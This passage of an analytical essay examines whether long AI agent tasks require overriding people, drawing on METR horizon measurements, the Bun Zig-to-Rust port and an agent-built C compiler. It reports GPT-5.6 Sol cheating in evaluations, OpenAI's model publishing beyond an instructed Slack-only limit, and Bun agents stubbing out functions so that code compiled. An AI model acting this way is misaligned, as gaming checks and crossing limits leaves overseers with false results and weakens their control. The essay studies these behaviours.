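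METR's figures suggest that a model doesn't need to break the rules to do tasks that take people most of a working day. METR measured a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting only runs in which it found no cheating as successes. That is about twice the 5.3 hours it measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in January. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was the model that METR had caught cheating most often. Its honest successes show that cheating was unnecessary in those runs, but a model without that tendency might also give up sooner on hard tasks.

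In usage data, people interrupt most often to provide something the agent lacks, and they make most of the planning decisions, so an agent doing ordinary coding work does better by listening to them. When auto mode blocks an action, there is usually another acceptable way to proceed, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one or asks the user.

Christiano argued that if an agent pursues whatever its prompt asks for, people can control it by changing the prompt. The prompt can also include a limit, as in "find an improvement, but post it only to Slack". OpenAI's model had this instruction and still published elsewhere, so control through the prompt was weaker over a long run than his argument suggests. But if the model did this because of poor memory or confusion about whose instructions took priority, the failure does not show that it had a goal of its own. Training can address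 both problems, and OpenAI's result on memory is some evidence that such training works.

The evidence suggests that long tasks do not require an agent to override people, but do not prevent it either. If the grader does not check for violations of limits, an agent that crosses them can get the same score as one that respects them. Soares could accept this and still expect the ability to complete long tasks and the ability to override people to develop together, as they did in OpenAI's model before its retraining.

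OpenAI reports that the retrained model stayed aligned for longer, but the most useful missing measurement is whether it could still solve problems as hard as the ones it had solved before. If it could, persistence towards the goal would be separable from willingness to cross limits in at least one capable system. If it became less capable as it became less willing to cross limits, that would be evidence for Soares's view.

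## Eleven days of porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Most experiments on disturbances test one kind at a time and last minutes. In a project lasting many days, several kinds occur together, and the software and people around the agents help handle them. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

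Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that porting 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. The port used about 50 Claude Code workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks to many agents in a loop, and these ran mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner wanted to leave Zig because it relies on programmers to free memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when its code freed memory twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he had reasons to present the project well.

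### Dividing and checking the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents then worked out, for each data field that points to memory, which part of the program should free that memory. They listed the results in a table of 2,253 rows, according to *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), a study of the project's history that an outsider made with AI research agents. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

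At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four separate copies of the code. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but none of the writer's reasoning, because Sumner expected an agent to be too lenient with its own code. The work went through four stages:

1. Translate every file without compiling anything.
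2. Fix the compiler's errors, one crate (a unit of Rust code) at a time.
3. Get Bun's basic commands to run.
4. Fix the failing tests, first on the project's own machine and then on a service that tests six platforms.

Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. They make about 1.39 million checks on Linux. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody deleted or skipped any tests. The computation for the port would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

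### What went wrong, and who dealt with it

| Kind | Disturbance | Number reported | Who handled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and environment | Disk froze for minutes at a time | Not given | Sumner found the cause but reports no fix |
| Tools and environment | Machine ran out of disk space and crashed | "Several" crashes | Harness limits helped only in part |
| Agents' earlier results | Agents disturbed one another's unsaved work | Three commands, minutes after the start | Sumner noticed, and Claude rewrote the workflow |
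| Agents' earlier results | Compiler errors | About 16,000 | Compiler listed them, agents fixed them |
| Agents' earlier results | Empty functions in place of working ones | Not given | Sumner added a rule, reviewing agents enforced it |
| Agents' earlier results | Failing test files | 972, then 23 two days later | Tests found them, agents fixed them |
| Agents' earlier results | Regressions (old features that the port broke) | 19 known | Found after the merge, all since fixed |
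| Changed request | None to the product itself | None | Nobody |
| False or hostile inputs | Conflicting advice in the two guides | Not given | Reviewing agents and Sumner, before the port began |
| Human interruption | Sumner changing the workflows | Not given | Claude resumed the work under new rules |

The largest numbers are counts of the agents' own mistakes, partly because Sumner had banned compiling during the translation stage, knowing that errors would follow. Many errors also came from circular dependencies between parts of the program, which Zig had allowed but Rust does not allow between crates. Sumner had tried to untangle them before the port, but some remained, so one workflow decided where the code should go and another moved it. The 16,000 errors appeared after that.

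The collisions between agents began about two minutes into the main translation. Agents sharing one folder ran commands that set aside, restored and discarded unsaved changes, which affected files that other agents were writing. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude add a rule banning every version-control command except one that saves a specific file, and later split the work between the four copies.

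At the compiling stage, Sumner told the agents to get all the crates to compile. Some replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compiled but didn't achieve what he intended. Others wrote long comments to defend workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and Sumner wrote that such tests needed stronger isolation than a request in a prompt. The operating system therefore enforced limits on memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

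Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days, reading outputs and having Claude edit the workflows. His direct share of the code was small. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commit log, found that 88 of the 6,755 commits (saved changes), or 1.3%, had the time zone of his own computer. But commits are a poor measure of his influence, because one edit to a workflow could change what 64 agents did next.

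### Absorption without an agent that absorbs

A compiler error stops its crate from building, so its c in the formula for success over time is close to 1. A process that ignored the 16,000 errors would have failed. No agent had to find its own mistakes and then return to its original task, because the compiler wrote the errors to a file, a script divided them up, and agents that might never have seen the code before fixed them.

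The target was also stored outside the agents. In *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) recommends using a script to determine what remains to be done by checking which translated files exist on disk. If an agent crashes, gives up or falsely claims to have finished, its file is still missing and the script assigns it again. The script keeps the project moving toward its target despite obstacles, as Soares expected a goal-directed system to do for itself, but only when the script can detect those obstacles.

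Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 90% chance of translating each of the 1,448 files correctly. It would have practically no chance of getting them all right on the first pass, and about 145 would be wrong. If a check finds every wrong file and a fresh agent retries each one with the same 90% chance, about 14 would be wrong after the second pass and probably none after the fourth. But if the check misses one wrong file in twenty, about 8 wrong files would remain however many passes follow.

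No check at the time covered the disturbances that Sumner had to handle. The first workflow had no check for agents discarding each other's changes, and the compiler accepted the empty functions. Soares thought long tasks require responding to surprises like these, and in this project that was mainly Sumner's job. He gave most agents narrow jobs, so the project does not show whether an agent in his place could have done the same.

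Anthropic reports another port, in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran the whole process three times, revising the rules and discarding the output after each of the first two runs. He had no test suite to reuse, so Claude wrote a script that compared the old and new programs in seven realistic scenarios. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and spent four nights running them unattended and fixing what broke. An agent can therefore supply some of the checks, although Krieger still decided when to discard a run. Because he revised the rules each time, his restarts did not repeat the same bad plan, whereas many restarts would have in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

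### What came out after the merge

Sumner explains several of the 19 regressions. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) runs in every build of the program. The Rust port used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the build that users get. The removed code included a step that Bun needed to reload web pages correctly, so pages no longer reloaded correctly for users, though they still did in the developers' build.

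Another regression came from an agent setting a limit to a temporary value of 64, where the original was 2,048. The agent wrote in a comment that a later stage should replace the value, but none did. Bun could then store about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects. Neither the reviewers nor the tests caught the unfinished line, despite the comment. In June, Sumner (2026) cleared up 2,327 leftover markers of this type in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*. Some were outdated notes, but others marked small, real bugs.

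Outsiders also found things that his account omits or mentions only briefly. Michaellady counted 49 commits on the main line that undid earlier ones, and found no approving human review on the merged change. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. When agents' changes conflicted, the workflows automatically kept one side, which can silently delete someone's work, though michaellady did not show that this happened. The team also removed the agents' lists of known defects just before the merge, which makes the project harder to check.

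A security review within two days of the merge found 36 weaknesses. The team dropped three automatic repairs, two because they would have introduced new memory errors and one because it did not fix the weakness. Before the merge, the project's own agents had confirmed 23 places where the compiler produced wrong machine code, and michaellady found one still unfixed. Michaellady's study also has errors, and its seventh version withdraws an earlier claim that the team had skipped a systematic repair.

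The port was meant to improve memory safety, but the first version also had gaps in that area. Rust's compiler does not fully check code that programmers mark as "unsafe". A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that most could be removed. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) also describes a function not marked unsafe that could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer owned, but only when used in particular ways.

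Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of Rust that nobody had reviewed. Kelley's relationship with Sumner had broken down, but the 19 regressions, all of which got past the tests, support his objection. Liu (2026) adds that a passing test suite is weak evidence of how a program behaves under stress or when several things happen at once.

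Rust's compiler also checked the port, and it rejects some of the errors that the old tests had missed. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version, though some of those fixes came from work after the port.

The port works in ordinary use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and in July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. He noted the same day that Bun's latest numbered release was still the Zig version and that the Rust version was available only as a preview.

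Success stories are also a selected sample. *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, a report from before the merge, quotes Sumner as saying there was a "very high chance" he would throw the code away. If he had, he would probably have written less about it. Anthropic reports ten migrations in a month but does not say how many attempts people abandoned.

### A C compiler built with less supervision

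Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents more independence in an earlier project. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel.

The 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions, so even if all of them had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. A loop started a new session whenever one ended, and each new agent read progress notes that earlier ones had left. No agent managed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose again.

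The agents handled many disturbances without help, including frequent conflicts between their changes. One agent accidentally shut down the program running its own loop, so nothing was left to restart it. Carlini does not say whether he restarted it himself.

Other problems needed Carlini to step in. Once nearly all the tests passed, the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large job rather than hundreds of small ones. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the new one. If the kernel then worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the new compiler, and if it failed, the agent could narrow the search among them. This let each agent work on a different part of the problem.

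Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes, but he says features and fixes still frequently broke things and he could not fully overcome several remaining limitations.

| Handled by | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Compiler errors, failing tests, faults that reviewers found | Conflicting changes, most failing tests |
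| The harness | Listing errors, limiting memory use | Restarting sessions, preventing duplicate work, shortening test runs |
| The engineer | Rules against discarding work and writing empty functions | Comparison with GCC, stricter tests |
| Nobody, or only in part | Machine crashes, faults that reached the merge | Late breakage of old features |

The division of labor was similar for Carlini's agents, although they worked without active supervision. The model repaired faults that checks exposed, the harness kept the work going, and the engineer changed the process when the checks failed to guide the agents. Carlini writes that he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

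The model also mattered. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real program. He does not say whether he kept the harness the same, so his results don't provide the controlled comparison of model and harness that Chen and colleagues found missing.

One shortfall came from the difficulty of the task, not from a disturbance. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts in an old mode that needs a piece of code smaller than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for this step. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, so a test that checks only whether Linux starts would overstate the result. Simon Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who judged the code closer to a good textbook compiler than to an experimental research compiler.

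### Disturbances that the projects were spared

Sumner never changed what he wanted the agents to build. The old program defined the correct behavior, including details nobody had written down, and the port took only 11 days. The tests did change slightly. Some expected Bun to reject very deeply nested files, but the Rust version could read them, so the team adjusted those tests. Michaellady's concern that the test suite changed during the port is fair in general, but in this case the new behavior was better.

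Sumner changed the rules for how the agents should work by having Claude rewrite the workflow, and the agents resumed with the new rule in their instructions. An agent that starts with the current rules does not have to give up old ones halfway through its work. In a project run this way, the harness can handle part of the change in rules, just as it absorbs some of the other disturbances, so the project's success is weak evidence that any one agent would respond well to a correction in its sixth hour.

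Neither engineer reports a hostile input. Carlini's agents had no internet access. Sumner's agents worked mainly on Bun's own code, which is public. His translation guide appeared on the discussion site Hacker News, so outsiders knew about his method, but they would still have needed a way to get text to the agents to influence them.

The work was also unusually easy to divide and to judge. Most translated files could go to different agents, which Anthropic gives as a reason such ports suit AI. Part of the Bun port is therefore closer to METR's thousand one-hour problems than to a single long task. The compiling and testing stages were harder to divide because a repair in one file could break another. Krieger's port shows that a ready-made test suite is not essential, but he still had a working program to compare against, and a new product would have neither.

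Finally, almost everything the agents did before the merge was reversible. Sumner could undo a bad change or delete the whole branch, and users would have kept the Zig version. Reviewers, tests and fresh agents could therefore absorb a mistake hours or days after it happened. When an agent sends letters to donors or publishes a result, the check has to come before the action.
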